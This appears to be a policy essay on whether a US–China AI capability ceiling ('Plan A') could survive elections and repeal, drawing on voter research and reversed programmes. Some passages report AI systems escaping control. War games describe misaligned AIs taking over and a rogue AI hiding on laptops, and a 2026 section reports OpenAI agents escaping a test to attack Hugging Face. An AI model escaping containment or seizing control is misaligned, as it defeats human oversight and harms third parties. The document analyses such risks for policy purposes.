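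Dave Friedman also objects that Plan A treats the United States as one actor. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear claims about property, and states influence energy and construction. He argues that fear does not remove these obstacles, because a government that can do one task may be unable to do another. The response to the pandemic supports this argument. The tax service already had records for most households and sent tens of millions of payments within about a month. But Congress chose a flat $600 for the unemployed partly because many states' old computer systems could not calculate a share of each worker's former pay.

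Inspecting AI is a newer task than paying benefits, and Friedman notes that the plan's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or behind schedule. Kokotajlo answers that the two governments could begin today by sending people to check that the chips are switched off. He estimates that a crash programme could get new, transparent data centres working in six to eighteen months, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars. His answer meets the technical objection, though at great cost to companies with idle chips, but it doesn't show how a president would get the programme through Congress and the courts.

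As an alternative, Dave Friedman suggests crisis hotlines, limited inspections of civilian data centres, reversible concessions and domestic laws that can survive a change of leader, with Plan A as a distant endpoint. Kokotajlo has moved some way towards this view. He now wishes the scenario had put American regulation first, partly because China would take more seriously a government that had already restrained its own companies. He suggests, for example, requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 percent for research and training, which he guesses might slow progress by 25 to 50 percent. The remaining disagreement is largely about time. Small agreements take years to build on one another, but Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028.

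### A deal without a way to settle disputes

1a3orn's main doubt is about the content of the agreement between the two governments. Plan A describes in detail how each could see and destroy the other's new data centres, but says little about how they would settle disagreements before it came to that. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 towards AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators do not, so the US president telephones Xi Jinping and they threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives in. 1a3orn asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

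A Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but argued that even a loose arrangement would improve on the present race. 1a3orn answered that the looseness makes the deal harder to accept. Leaders would be exchanging an uncertain danger from AI for a definite danger from their greatest rival. Radar can detect incoming missiles, but the only evidence of a dangerous training run might be the judgement of experts who disagree. China might also destroy the new data centres for an unrelated reason, such as its economy depending on them less, or might fear that an unstable American president would do so.

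The last possibility matters most for a plan that has to outlast several presidents. Chinese leaders could assess the president who signed, but they would also be giving the same power over their data centres to whoever won in 2032 and 2036. A dispute procedure with fixed steps and waiting periods would reduce that risk, and such a procedure is easier to negotiate before a crisis than during one.

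### Warnings that come too late

A warning has to be frightening enough to change policy but leave people enough control to carry out the new policy. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China often turn towards a global shutdown, though not in most games, and usually too late. Three or four games ended with most data centres shut down while a rogue AI hid on scattered laptops.

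About ten games started from an informal agreement between the two countries to try something like Plan A, and these went much better on average. Kokotajlo recalls that in roughly two of them, the countries limited computing power without opening up research, and safety work made little progress. After a couple of years, a new US administration "let off the brakes", and misaligned AIs took over. Ten games among people interested in AI cannot measure how often real presidents would do this, but they suggest that ending an inherited restriction seems natural to someone playing a new president, even when the exercise is about the danger of ending it.

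### The incidents of 2026

The argument had an early test in 2026. After the alarm over Claude Mythos, President Trump signed an order on 2 June that asks AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treats it as a sharp change of position. The order also covers cybersecurity and cybercrime (Greenberg Traurig, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models*, 2026). But companies take part voluntarily, and the government gains no power to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

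Kokotajlo draws more hope from another reversal. By his account, an administration that had demonized AI licensing as its predecessor's idea suddenly ordered a halt to the deployment of Claude because it feared that users could get around the model's safeguards. He concludes that a government can recognize a danger and act quickly. The example supports his point about speed, but an order against one product is very different from a standing limit on all companies.

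The second event came in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August, but *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished in September. On 29 September the administration announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, according to the Los Angeles Times.

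| Response | What holds companies to it | What could end or weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| June order on early access to models | Their own consent | A new order, or companies that stop cooperating |
| August testing framework | Their own consent | The same, with few outsiders able to notice |
| September accord with industry | Their own promises | A company that expects to gain by leaving |
| California's lawsuit | A court, if the state wins | A settlement or defeat |

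These responses came quickly by Washington's standards, and all of them were still in place or pending in early December. But a later president could very easily abandon the federal ones. The lawsuit could force changes at OpenAI against the White House's wishes, though one case about one attack would not limit how capable models may become.

Supporters can reply that both events were mild compared with what is coming, and Alexander's account does call for several events. But this reply can excuse any weak response. A fairer test would be whether Congress passes a law within about a year of the July attack giving a funded agency the power to stop a dangerous release.

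After the attack, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the chance of Plan D, the full-speed race, from 30 to 20 percent, but raised his estimate for Plan A only from 15 to 18 percent. Most of the ten points taken from Plan D went to courses other than Plan A. If the odds of the deal lasting are unchanged, the chance that Plan A both starts and stays in good order for ten years rises only from about 8 to about 9 percent.

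## Whether voters punish long-range policy

The theory that elections favour quick benefits assumes that voters either dislike paying now for protection later or fail to notice when a government provides it. Researchers have tested this mostly on natural disasters, because floods and storms occur independently of the electoral calendar and governments spend money both before and after a disaster.

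### Relief wins votes, prevention does not

For almost every US county, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra 2009) compares presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. It divides that spending into relief, which arrived after a disaster (such as payments to farmers who had lost crops), and preparedness, such as flood control and emergency training. The statistical model controls for lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections.

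Where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government also spent far more on relief, at about $3 billion a year compared with $195 million a year for preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

Neglecting preparedness was expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1 percent more preparedness, costing about $6.7 million, cut damage in a single election cycle by $49.4 million, or more than $7 for each dollar spent. They put the total saving at about $15 per dollar, discounting later savings at 4 percent a year and assuming that the defences wear out at 6 percent a year. Given the margin of error, the saving in one cycle could be between about $1.60 and $13 per dollar, though even the lowest figure is a good return. An extra dollar would probably save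 less than the average one, since governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

Healy and Malhotra call these voters myopic, but their own tests suggest that delay was not the main problem. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over all three years, whereas under Nordhaus's theory voters give recent events more weight. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no more votes than longer ones. Who received the money mattered more. Relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris did not. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness money went to individuals, so voters may have been ignoring public goods in general rather than prevention in particular.

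The sums were also tiny. In the three years before the 2000 election, preparedness came to $1.59 a person and relief to $34.50. Few voters could have noticed the $1.59, let alone resented it. The study is good evidence that a president gains nothing from a little more prevention, but much weaker evidence about a large programme with obvious burdens, such as a capability ceiling.

Voters may have responded better to a programme that was more visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency chose 57 communities, gave each $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness, and worked with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in those communities than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because they could not rule out that other differences between the places explained the result.

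### Voters who say they prefer prevention

If voters simply don't know about prevention, they might reward it once they are told. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69 percent said the government should put prevention first, while 20 percent chose relief. Prevention had majority support even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government.

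Respondents also rated imaginary governors running for re-election. Some had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and others had refused. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would definitely vote for the governor rose by 9.9 points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

People may give survey answers that make them look good, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found eleven referendums between 1990 and 2022 in which state legislatures asked voters to approve spending on disaster prevention alone. Voters approved nine of them, or 82 percent, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums. With only eleven cases, one more defeat would have put prevention slightly below the average. Still, these voters were approving real money, including $4.1 billion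 for flood control in California. Two-thirds of voters in Los Angeles County supported that measure, although most of the work was elsewhere.

The two studies are compatible because Healy and Malhotra measured how voters reacted to spending that most of them had probably never heard of, whereas Gilens and colleagues told respondents exactly what each governor had done. Politicians may be part of the reason voters don't hear about prevention. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise prevention.

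That is encouraging for a long-range AI plan, but the imaginary governors had no opponents paying for advertisements about the taxes. The survey did give respondents arguments for relief, and support for putting prevention first fell only from 0.80 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a few sentences in a survey are much milder than an election campaign by an industry with billions at stake.

### How long gratitude lasts

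A government that does get credit for a policy may need that credit to last. In August 2002 the river Elbe flooded eastern Germany, about a month before a federal election that Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats expected to lose. The government sent 45,000 soldiers and set up a €7.1 billion relief fund, and many victims received money before they voted.

Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, compared how the Social Democrats' vote share changed in 29 flooded districts and in the rest of the country. Between 1994 and 1998, it had changed almost identically in both groups. In 2002, the flood response raised the party's share in the flooded districts by about 7 percentage points. About 2 points of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and by 2009 the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

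Voters' goodwill lasted longer than many theories of forgetful voters predict, but it faded quickly, from 7 points to 2 in three years, a loss of about a third of what remained each year. A president who won the same goodwill by signing an AI agreement in 2029 would have about 2 points left in November 2032. Bechtel and Hainmueller regard their result as an upper bound because the aid was huge, fast and easy to trace to the government. An agreement to inspect data centres has none of those advantages.

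### Impatience or doubt

Voters might undervalue a distant benefit because they would rather have it sooner or because they doubt that it will ever arrive. The two reasons can look identical in an opinion poll. The plan from earlier costs 1 now and returns 4 in twelve years. An impatient voter who discounts the future by 12 percent a year values that return at 4 × 0.88¹², or 0.86, and rejects the plan. A patient voter who sees a 12 percent chance each year that the government will abandon the plan also values the return at 0.86 and rejects it.

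Suppose Congress adopts commitment devices that halve the yearly risk of abandonment. The doubtful voter's value rises to 4 × 0.94¹², or 1.9, and she supports the plan. The impatient voter's value stays at 0.86, because she objects to the wait rather than the risk of abandonment. If doubt is the main reason for opposition, a device that makes a plan last also makes it easier to adopt.

Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tried to separate the two motives in *Does Timing Matter?* (2008). They asked 1,067 American adults about an imaginary reform of Social Security, the public pension system, in which a modest tax rise and benefit cut now would prevent much larger ones later. They randomly varied whether the larger ones were 5, 10 or 40 years away. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was 0.10 lower at 40 years than at 5. This may understate the effect of delay, because respondents in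 the 40-year group did not fully believe the date and typically guessed about 20 years.

Across all versions, about 59 percent of respondents opposed the reform, even though it promised to spare them larger losses later. Delay therefore explains only part of the opposition, and a government that imposes visible costs faces resistance even when the benefit comes fairly soon.

The evidence on trust is suggestive but mixed. Among people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money, willingness to pay was 18.4 points lower for the 40-year version than for the 5-year version. Among people who thought it wasted less, there was no detectable difference. But this result comes from the last and narrowest of six analyses, and a broader measure of trust in government showed no such pattern.

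The published article has stronger evidence because it draws on a second wave of respondents. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, conclude that the bias towards the present comes largely from uncertainty about whether a policy will work and whether politicians will stick to it. They found little sign of impatience. The experiment *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, which offered people policies whose benefits would arrive only after several electoral cycles, also found just a slight preference for earlier rewards.

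Later experiments tested how institutions affect voters' willingness to pay. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews 2013) reports that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment if the law reserved the money in a trust fund. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government rather than Congress would oversee the project. The first result supports earmarked funding for AI inspectors. The second is a problem for Plan A, which has to rely on the federal government because local governments can't negotiate a capability ceiling with China. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 17 percent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time.

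### When prevention looks like waste

Voters may have good reason to punish a government for prevention. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, model voters who are fully rational but cannot see what motivates their politicians. These voters re-elect incumbents who they know spend too little on preventing disasters, and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

A simplified example shows how it can make sense for voters to punish long-range policy. Suppose 70 percent of mayors are honest and build a levee only when the town needs one, which happens one time in five. The other 30 percent are corrupt and always build, because contractors pay them to. Voters can see the levee but cannot judge whether the town needed it. Of 100 mayors, 14 honest ones and 30 corrupt ones will build, so a mayor who builds has only a 32 percent chance of being honest. A randomly chosen challenger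 has a 70 percent chance, so voters sensibly prefer her. Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs then stop building levees that the town needs.

A trustworthy engineer would solve this problem, though better-informed or more patient voters would not. If mayors could build only when she certified the need, corrupt mayors would build no more often than honest ones, and building would no longer count against anyone. Voters could be similarly suspicious of an AI ceiling, since a president might impose one to protect favoured companies or to gain control over computing. Independent evaluators could certify the need for a ceiling, as the engineer does for building, but this would help only if voters trusted them.

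Gilens and colleagues found that fear of corruption was not among the stronger reasons people gave for preferring relief. But their survey described the governor's spending as prevention, so respondents did not have to judge whether it was waste. In an actual campaign, opponents would argue that the spending was waste.

### Budgets before elections

If voters strongly rewarded quick benefits, governments should spend noticeably more before elections. Mandon and Cazals (2019) pooled 1,037 statistical results from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers had selectively reported results showing such manipulation, although this bias has shrunk over the past 25 years.

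Other pooled estimates do find a small increase in spending and debt around elections. *Political budget cycles and election outcomes* finds that government spending has a positive but fairly small effect on votes for the governing parties, which suggests that leaders have limited reason to spend more before an election.

This counts against the cruder versions of the theory, in which politicians bribe voters before every election and voters fall for it. It is less relevant to long-range prevention, because politicians have reason to neglect prevention every year, and comparing election years with other years would not reveal that.

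### What people want from AI rules

The public seems to favour regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, and found support for regulation in all seven countries. Respondents then chose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

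Safety mattered most to respondents, who were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This effect was about four times as large as that of either government control or international rules, both of which respondents also preferred on average. Left-right ideology made no difference to these choices, but people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety.

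The results are less favorable to Plan A in the United States and China, the two countries that would have to sign it. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. The Chinese preference for safety was also weak enough that it could have been due to chance. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did, which matters if politicians mostly hear from people like them.

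Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, not about a plan to prevent an AI takeover. Americans do seem to support safety rules even when the question mentions slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

But most voters probably do not share the plan's sense of urgency. In *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that 39 percent of US adults polled in August expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the company's staff who responded. To a voter who thinks such systems are decades away, a halt to new training in 2029 looks like an immediate sacrifice for a distant benefit.

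None of these surveys measures salience, or how much an issue affects how people vote. Suppose 75 percent of voters favour a capability ceiling and 25 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would change their vote over it, a candidate who backs the ceiling gains 1.5 percent of the electorate and loses 2.5 percent, so she is better off opposing it despite its majority support. Something similar happened with guns in 2013, when about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks on all buyers but the Senate blocked a bill to extend them to gun shows and online sales.

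Public concern about a danger can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, but not enough to explain such a fall. If people living below sea level stopped putting floods first within three years of Katrina, voters elsewhere could easily lose interest in an AI danger during a decade when nothing went wrong.

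### What the midterms showed about voters

Democrats won the US midterm elections of November 2026, a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That timing made the elections a fair test of whether alarm about AI affects how people vote. Hashim wrote in the publication Transformer that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but thought that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

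These two judgements are compatible. A ballot measure covers one issue, but a congressional race also involves prices, immigration and opinions of the president, so a voter who wants AI rules may still choose a candidate for other reasons. Politicians can also respond to an issue that has not yet decided an election if they expect it to matter in the next one.

AI was more prominent in the 2026 midterms than in any earlier campaign, but mostly for reasons unconnected with superintelligence. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Like disaster relief, these issues are immediate and involve identifiable victims. A politician could address each of them without limiting what AI companies may train.

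| Concern | A law that would answer it | Effect on a capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Make data centres pay for the power plants and lines they need | Slight; companies could still train anything they could afford |
| Jobs | Restrict the replacement of staff, or compensate them | Slight; it would limit how firms use AI, not how capable AI becomes |
| Children and chatbots | Require age checks and safer designs | None |
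| Losing control of AI | Limit training and inspect data centres | This law would be the ceiling |

The nearer concerns could still help a long-range plan. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A Congress that investigates chatbots will hire people who understand AI, and an agency that tests products for children could later test them for dangerous abilities. But a party could pass popular laws on bills and chatbots, tell voters that it had dealt with AI, and leave the ceiling alone.

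Plan A could even turn these voters against it on two of their concerns, power use and jobs. It favours larger data centres over better algorithms, which would give people who object to the centres' power use more reason to oppose it. Employment also still collapses in the scenario, so a voter who supported slowing AI in 2028 to save her job would probably have lost it by the 2036 election. A candidate who wanted to lift the ceiling could then tell her that the ceiling had not protected her.

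## Long-range programmes that politicians undid

Governments have broken many promises, but some programmes, such as Social Security, have lasted. Examples chosen to support either view prove little until we know how often laws and programmes end.

### How long laws last

*After Enactment*, by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010), followed the domestic programmes that the US government created between 1971 and 2003. The political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised the results in an interview on Grossmann's political science podcast. In each of its first ten years, a programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of "mutating or dying" and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. About 15 percent of programmes die within twenty years, and those that survive the first decade are much safer afterwards. Berry and colleagues also found that a programme is in more danger when the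 party balance in Congress moves away from what it was when the programme was created.

At 4.5 percent a year, about 63 percent of programmes would get through ten years unaltered. Friedman's figure for Plan A's agreement implies a yearly risk of 6.3 percent, which is only a little higher. Many of the changes that Berry and colleagues counted were probably harmless, but 6.3 percent still looks optimistic. Unlike an ordinary federal programme, Plan A depends on China's cooperation and would hold back the country's richest firms.

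Outright repeal of a major law is rarer. The political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over sixty years and found that repeals were the least likely type to pass. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa gives three reasons, drawn partly from public choice. The sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade favours until they have a majority, but legislators voting on a repeal can only choose between the law and what came before it. People who benefit from the law defend it. So does the party that passed it, because a repeal would give its rivals a victory.

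Some Congresses repeal far more than others. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) describes Ragusa and Birkhead's data on major repeals from 1877 to 2012. Repeal was most likely when the majority party was united and had recently returned from a long spell in the minority. Republicans met both conditions in 1995, when they took control of both houses for the first time in forty years. For them, the model predicts that a one-standard-deviation rise in party unity would increase the probability of repeal by 208 percent. For a party that had controlled both houses throughout the previous decade, more unity made no difference.

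Ragusa adds that a law is most at risk in its first ten years. Plan A, which runs from 2029 to 2040, would fall almost entirely within that period. Its most dangerous opponent would be a party that lost badly in 2028, spent eight years promising to end the deal and won Congress in 2036, early in the pause. Votes from both parties at the start would help. Patashnik cites Ragusa and Birkhead's finding that a law backed by the whole majority party is more likely to be repealed than one backed by half of each party, even if the vote totals are the same.

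Repeal rates miss cuts to laws that stay on the books, including one in Ragusa's own forecast. Writing after the 2024 election, he gave the subsidies for semiconductors and clean energy that Democrats had passed in 2022 a good chance of surviving, because companies in Republican districts received them. Eighteen House Republicans had already asked their leader not to repeal the energy tax credits too soon. In July 2025 Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent, but it ended many of the clean-energy credits early, and only two House Republicans voted against the bill. Neither 2022 law was repealed as a whole, so a count of repeals would record both as surviving.

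### Why reforms for the general public erode

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines reforms that spread their benefits across the public and take something away from organised groups. Such reforms are hard to get through Congress, and Patashnik argues that the struggle continues after they pass. The majority that passed a reform eventually loses office, while the groups it defeated can regroup and try again. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, notes that politicians weakened most, but not all, of the reforms in Patashnik's book. Kelman had led one of those reforms, an overhaul of federal purchasing in the 1990s.

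In one of the quickest reversals, Congress added protection against very large medical bills to Medicare in 1988, charged older people extra for it, and repealed the law in 1989, before most of the benefits had begun. The IBM Center for The Business of Government recounts that older people objected to paying at once for benefits they would receive later. The people who paid were largely the people who would benefit, so the law failed more because the charges came before the benefits than because a narrow interest lobbied against it.

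A law can also survive while losing the parts that impose burdens. Scheffler (2024) calls the lost provisions of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health insurance law, its "ghosts". Some disappeared before they took effect. Patashnik's examples include a tax on expensive health plans and a board meant to restrain Medicare spending, both of which economists had considered important for controlling costs. The ban on charging sick people higher premiums was popular from the start, and it remains. A law that combined a capability ceiling with a citizen's dividend could likewise survive in name for decades after losing the ceiling.

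Patashnik and Kent Weaver argue that reformers can often see this danger in advance. A policy is likely to be in trouble if its benefits are diffuse and it imposes large, early losses on a small group. A capability ceiling meets both conditions. Reforms last longer when they lead firms to make investments that depend on the reform, or when they weaken the opponents' organisations, as airline deregulation did by abolishing the regulator that had protected the old airlines. A ceiling might create a safety-testing industry with a stake in keeping it, but it would leave the leading AI firms in business and growing richer.

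Patashnik also advises legislators who cannot make everything permanent to give expiry dates to the benefits whose recipients will demand renewal. The parts with weak constituencies should last as long as possible, preferably at least ten years. For an AI plan, that means giving the dividend an expiry date and making the ceiling permanent. Politicians would be tempted to do the reverse, because a temporary ceiling is easier to pass.

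### Four reversals

All four programmes in the table failed, so they can help show what causes failure but not how often it happens. Public choice can explain a reversal caused by electoral timing, an organised group or a local veto. It is much less useful for explaining a reversal by a government that looked at the evidence and honestly changed its mind.

| Programme | Promise | When the costs fell | Reversal |
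|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare payment formula, 1997 | Keep spending on doctors in line with national income | Whenever spending exceeded the target, from 2002 | Postponed from 2003; repealed in April 2015 |
| US Nuclear Waste Policy Act, signed January 1983 | Start removing spent fuel from reactors by January 1998 | A small fee at once; a burden on the host state later | Administration abandoned the site in 2010 and funding stopped |
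| Australia's carbon price, July 2012 | Help cut emissions 80 percent below the 2000 level by 2050 | At once | Repealed in July 2014 |
| Iran nuclear agreement, July 2015 | Limit Iran's nuclear work for 10 to 15 years or longer | Sanctions relief from January 2016 | US left in May 2018 |

### The Medicare formula

Medicare pays doctors a set fee for each service. Congress added a formula in 1997 because it doubted that the fees alone would restrain total spending (Hahn and Mulvey 2013, *Medicare Physician Payment Updates and the Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) System*). A doctor who earns less per visit can schedule more visits. Under the formula, the target for spending on doctors grew roughly in line with national income per person. If spending exceeded the target, fees would fall in later years until Medicare had recovered the excess.

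Spending exceeded the target in 2002, and fees fell by 4.8 percent. No later cut took effect. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sustainable Growth Rate (SGR) and Medicare Physician Payments* (2015) lists 17 laws between 2003 and April 2014 that postponed the cuts, some for only a month. Three times in 2010, a postponement expired before Congress passed the next one, and once Congress had to restore the fees retroactively.

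Each delay made the next cut harder to accept. Suppose a $100 fee is due to fall by $5 this year and another $5 next year. If Congress freezes the fee this year but keeps the original target for next year, the fee must then fall by $10 at once. Congress wrote its postponements this way from 2006. The scheduled cut reached 27.4 percent for January 2012, and Brookings' *A primer on Medicare physician payment reform and the SGR* puts the one due in April 2015 at 21.2 percent. Congress had allowed a cut of 4.8 percent, but no legislator wanted to defend a cut of about a fifth to older voters.

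Budget rules also made it easier to postpone the cuts than to abolish them. The Congressional Budget Office had to assume that the cuts would take effect, so abolishing the formula counted as new spending even though hardly anyone still expected them. In July 2012 the office estimated that freezing fees for a decade would cost $273 billion. Medicare's spending on doctors then grew more slowly than expected, and by December 2013 the estimate had fallen to $117 billion. With the cost so much lower, congressional committees agreed on a replacement. President Obama signed the repeal on 16 April 2015, according to ProPublica, after large majorities of both parties had voted for it.

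The cost depends on the baseline. I.M. Matters' *What did 11 years, 16 patches and $154 billion get us?* (2014), from a physicians' organisation, put the cost of 16 postponements at nearly $154 billion. CBO's *Legislation Enacted in the 114th Congress That Affects Mandatory Spending or Revenues* estimated that the repeal would add $141 billion to deficits from 2015 to 2025. Supporters quoted in *Legislative Bulletin H.R. 2* (2015), a briefing on the bill, replied that the true cost was zero because the cuts had never happened, which was nearly right.

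The formula was also less of a failure than the repeated postponements suggest. Congress allowed fee increases totalling about 9 percent from 2003 to 2014, while consumer prices rose about 32 percent. Doctors spent those years lobbying to avoid a cut, which left them poorly placed to ask for a rise. The threat of cuts may have held fees down even though Congress never carried it out. An AI ceiling could survive in a similarly weakened form, with Congress granting increases smaller than companies wanted but larger than the law intended.

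Pressure from doctors' associations explains much of this. They had a lot at stake, and doctors' patients vote in large numbers. The electoral calendar explains less, since seven of the 17 laws passed in years without a federal election. The law professor Fred McChesney argued in *Money for Nothing* (1997) that politicians can profit by threatening a group with losses and then sparing it. His theory fits the postponements, which expired every few months and gave doctors a constant reason to lobby and donate, but it does not explain why Congress gave up the threat in 2015.

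Legislators also changed their minds about the method. The formula penalised all doctors for their combined spending, so a doctor who ordered an unnecessary scan kept the whole fee and bore only a tiny part of the resulting cut. One House committee approved a replacement by 51 votes to 0. An AI rule that measured the wrong thing could also deserve to be replaced. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel complains that many AI proposals lack evidence about both the problem and the remedy.

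The replacement set fee changes in advance for every future year, but Congress has altered them repeatedly since 2021. KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) reports that most doctors face an average cut of 2.31 percent in 2027, mainly because a one-year increase is expiring, and that Congress had not acted by mid-November. *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* (Blake, 2026) reports that the basic rate will fall from $33.40 to $32.63. From 2028 most doctors are due an increase of only 0.25 percent a year.

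Medicare actuaries Shatto and Clemens (2026), in *Projected Medicare Expenditures under an Illustrative Scenario with Alternative Payment Updates*, calculate that Medicare paid doctors 82 percent of private insurers' rates in 2011 and about 64 percent in 2025. Under current law, the figure would eventually fall to 23 percent. The actuaries think Congress will probably intervene before then so that patients can still find doctors.

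### Nuclear waste

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which President Reagan signed on 7 January 1983, was designed to last. Nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent into an earmarked fund for every kilowatt-hour they sold, or about $10 a year for a household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours. In return, the Energy Department signed contracts promising to start taking spent fuel by 31 January 1998. The department would compare several sites and build a first repository, which most people expected to be in the West, while looking for a second site in the East.

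Politicians abandoned the regional balance first. In January 1986 the department named possible eastern sites in seven states, but in May it suspended the eastern search, citing lower forecasts of waste. Republicans were defending Senate seats that November in four of the seven states. In December 1987 Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The other two finalists were in Texas and Washington, the home states of the Speaker and the majority leader of the House, while Nevada had two House members and little influence.

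The department missed the 1998 deadline because it was still studying the mountain. Nevada's resistance and tight budgets caused some of the delay, but the original timetable had also allowed too little time for the science. In 2002 President George W. Bush approved the site, Nevada's governor vetoed the decision, as the 1982 law allowed, and Congress overrode the veto.

Nevada did better through national politics. Harry Reid, one of its senators, became Senate majority leader in 2007, and the state was competitive in the 2008 presidential election, when Barack Obama campaigned against the repository. In 2010 his administration asked to withdraw the licence application, and Congress stopped funding the project, on which the government had spent about $15 billion. The following year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department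 had ended the project for policy reasons rather than technical or safety ones.

Donald Trump's first administration asked for money to restart the licensing process. It dropped the request in February 2020, at the start of another campaign in which Nevada was competitive. Politicians of both parties therefore gave way to the same local veto once Nevada's votes mattered to them. The costs of a capability ceiling could also fall heavily on one place, even though no single unwilling state would have to host it. Arizona, for example, has some of the country's largest chip factories and very close presidential elections.

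Courts held that the government had broken its contracts. By the autumn of 2024 it had paid power companies about $11 billion in damages, and the Energy Department expected to owe roughly $40 billion more. The payments come from a permanent federal fund for legal judgments, so no member of Congress has to propose or vote for them. Stopping Yucca Mountain won votes in Nevada at a cost that most taxpayers never noticed.

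The earmarked fund did not protect the programme either. Power companies paid into it until 2014, when a court order ended the fee. The fund holds more than $45 billion, but the department cannot spend it without a yearly vote in Congress. A fee on AI chips would have the same weakness unless Congress also let inspectors spend the proceeds without a yearly vote. In 2026 the United States still has no permanent repository for this fuel, and about 90,000 tonnes of it remain at more than 70 sites.

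### Australia's carbon price

Before Australia's August 2010 election, Prime Minister Julia Gillard said, "There will be no carbon tax under the government I lead." The election left her without a majority, and she needed support from the Greens, who wanted a carbon price. From 1 July 2012, several hundred large emitters paid A$23 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The price was to rise slightly each year until 2015, when a trading scheme would replace it.

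The government expected households to object, so it compensated them in advance by spending more than half of the revenue from the charge on tax cuts and higher pensions and benefits. Most poorer households were supposed to gain more than they paid. Voters noticed the charge more than the compensation. The charge raised household electricity prices by about 10 percent, on top of large increases caused mainly by spending on the network, and the opposition blamed it for much more of the total rise than it had caused.

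Tony Abbott, Australia's opposition leader, promised to "axe the tax" and won the election of September 2013. Parliament repealed the carbon tax on 17 July 2014, a little over two years after it began. Abbott kept most of the compensation that households had received for the tax, as public choice would predict, but those payments had not protected the policy from repeal.

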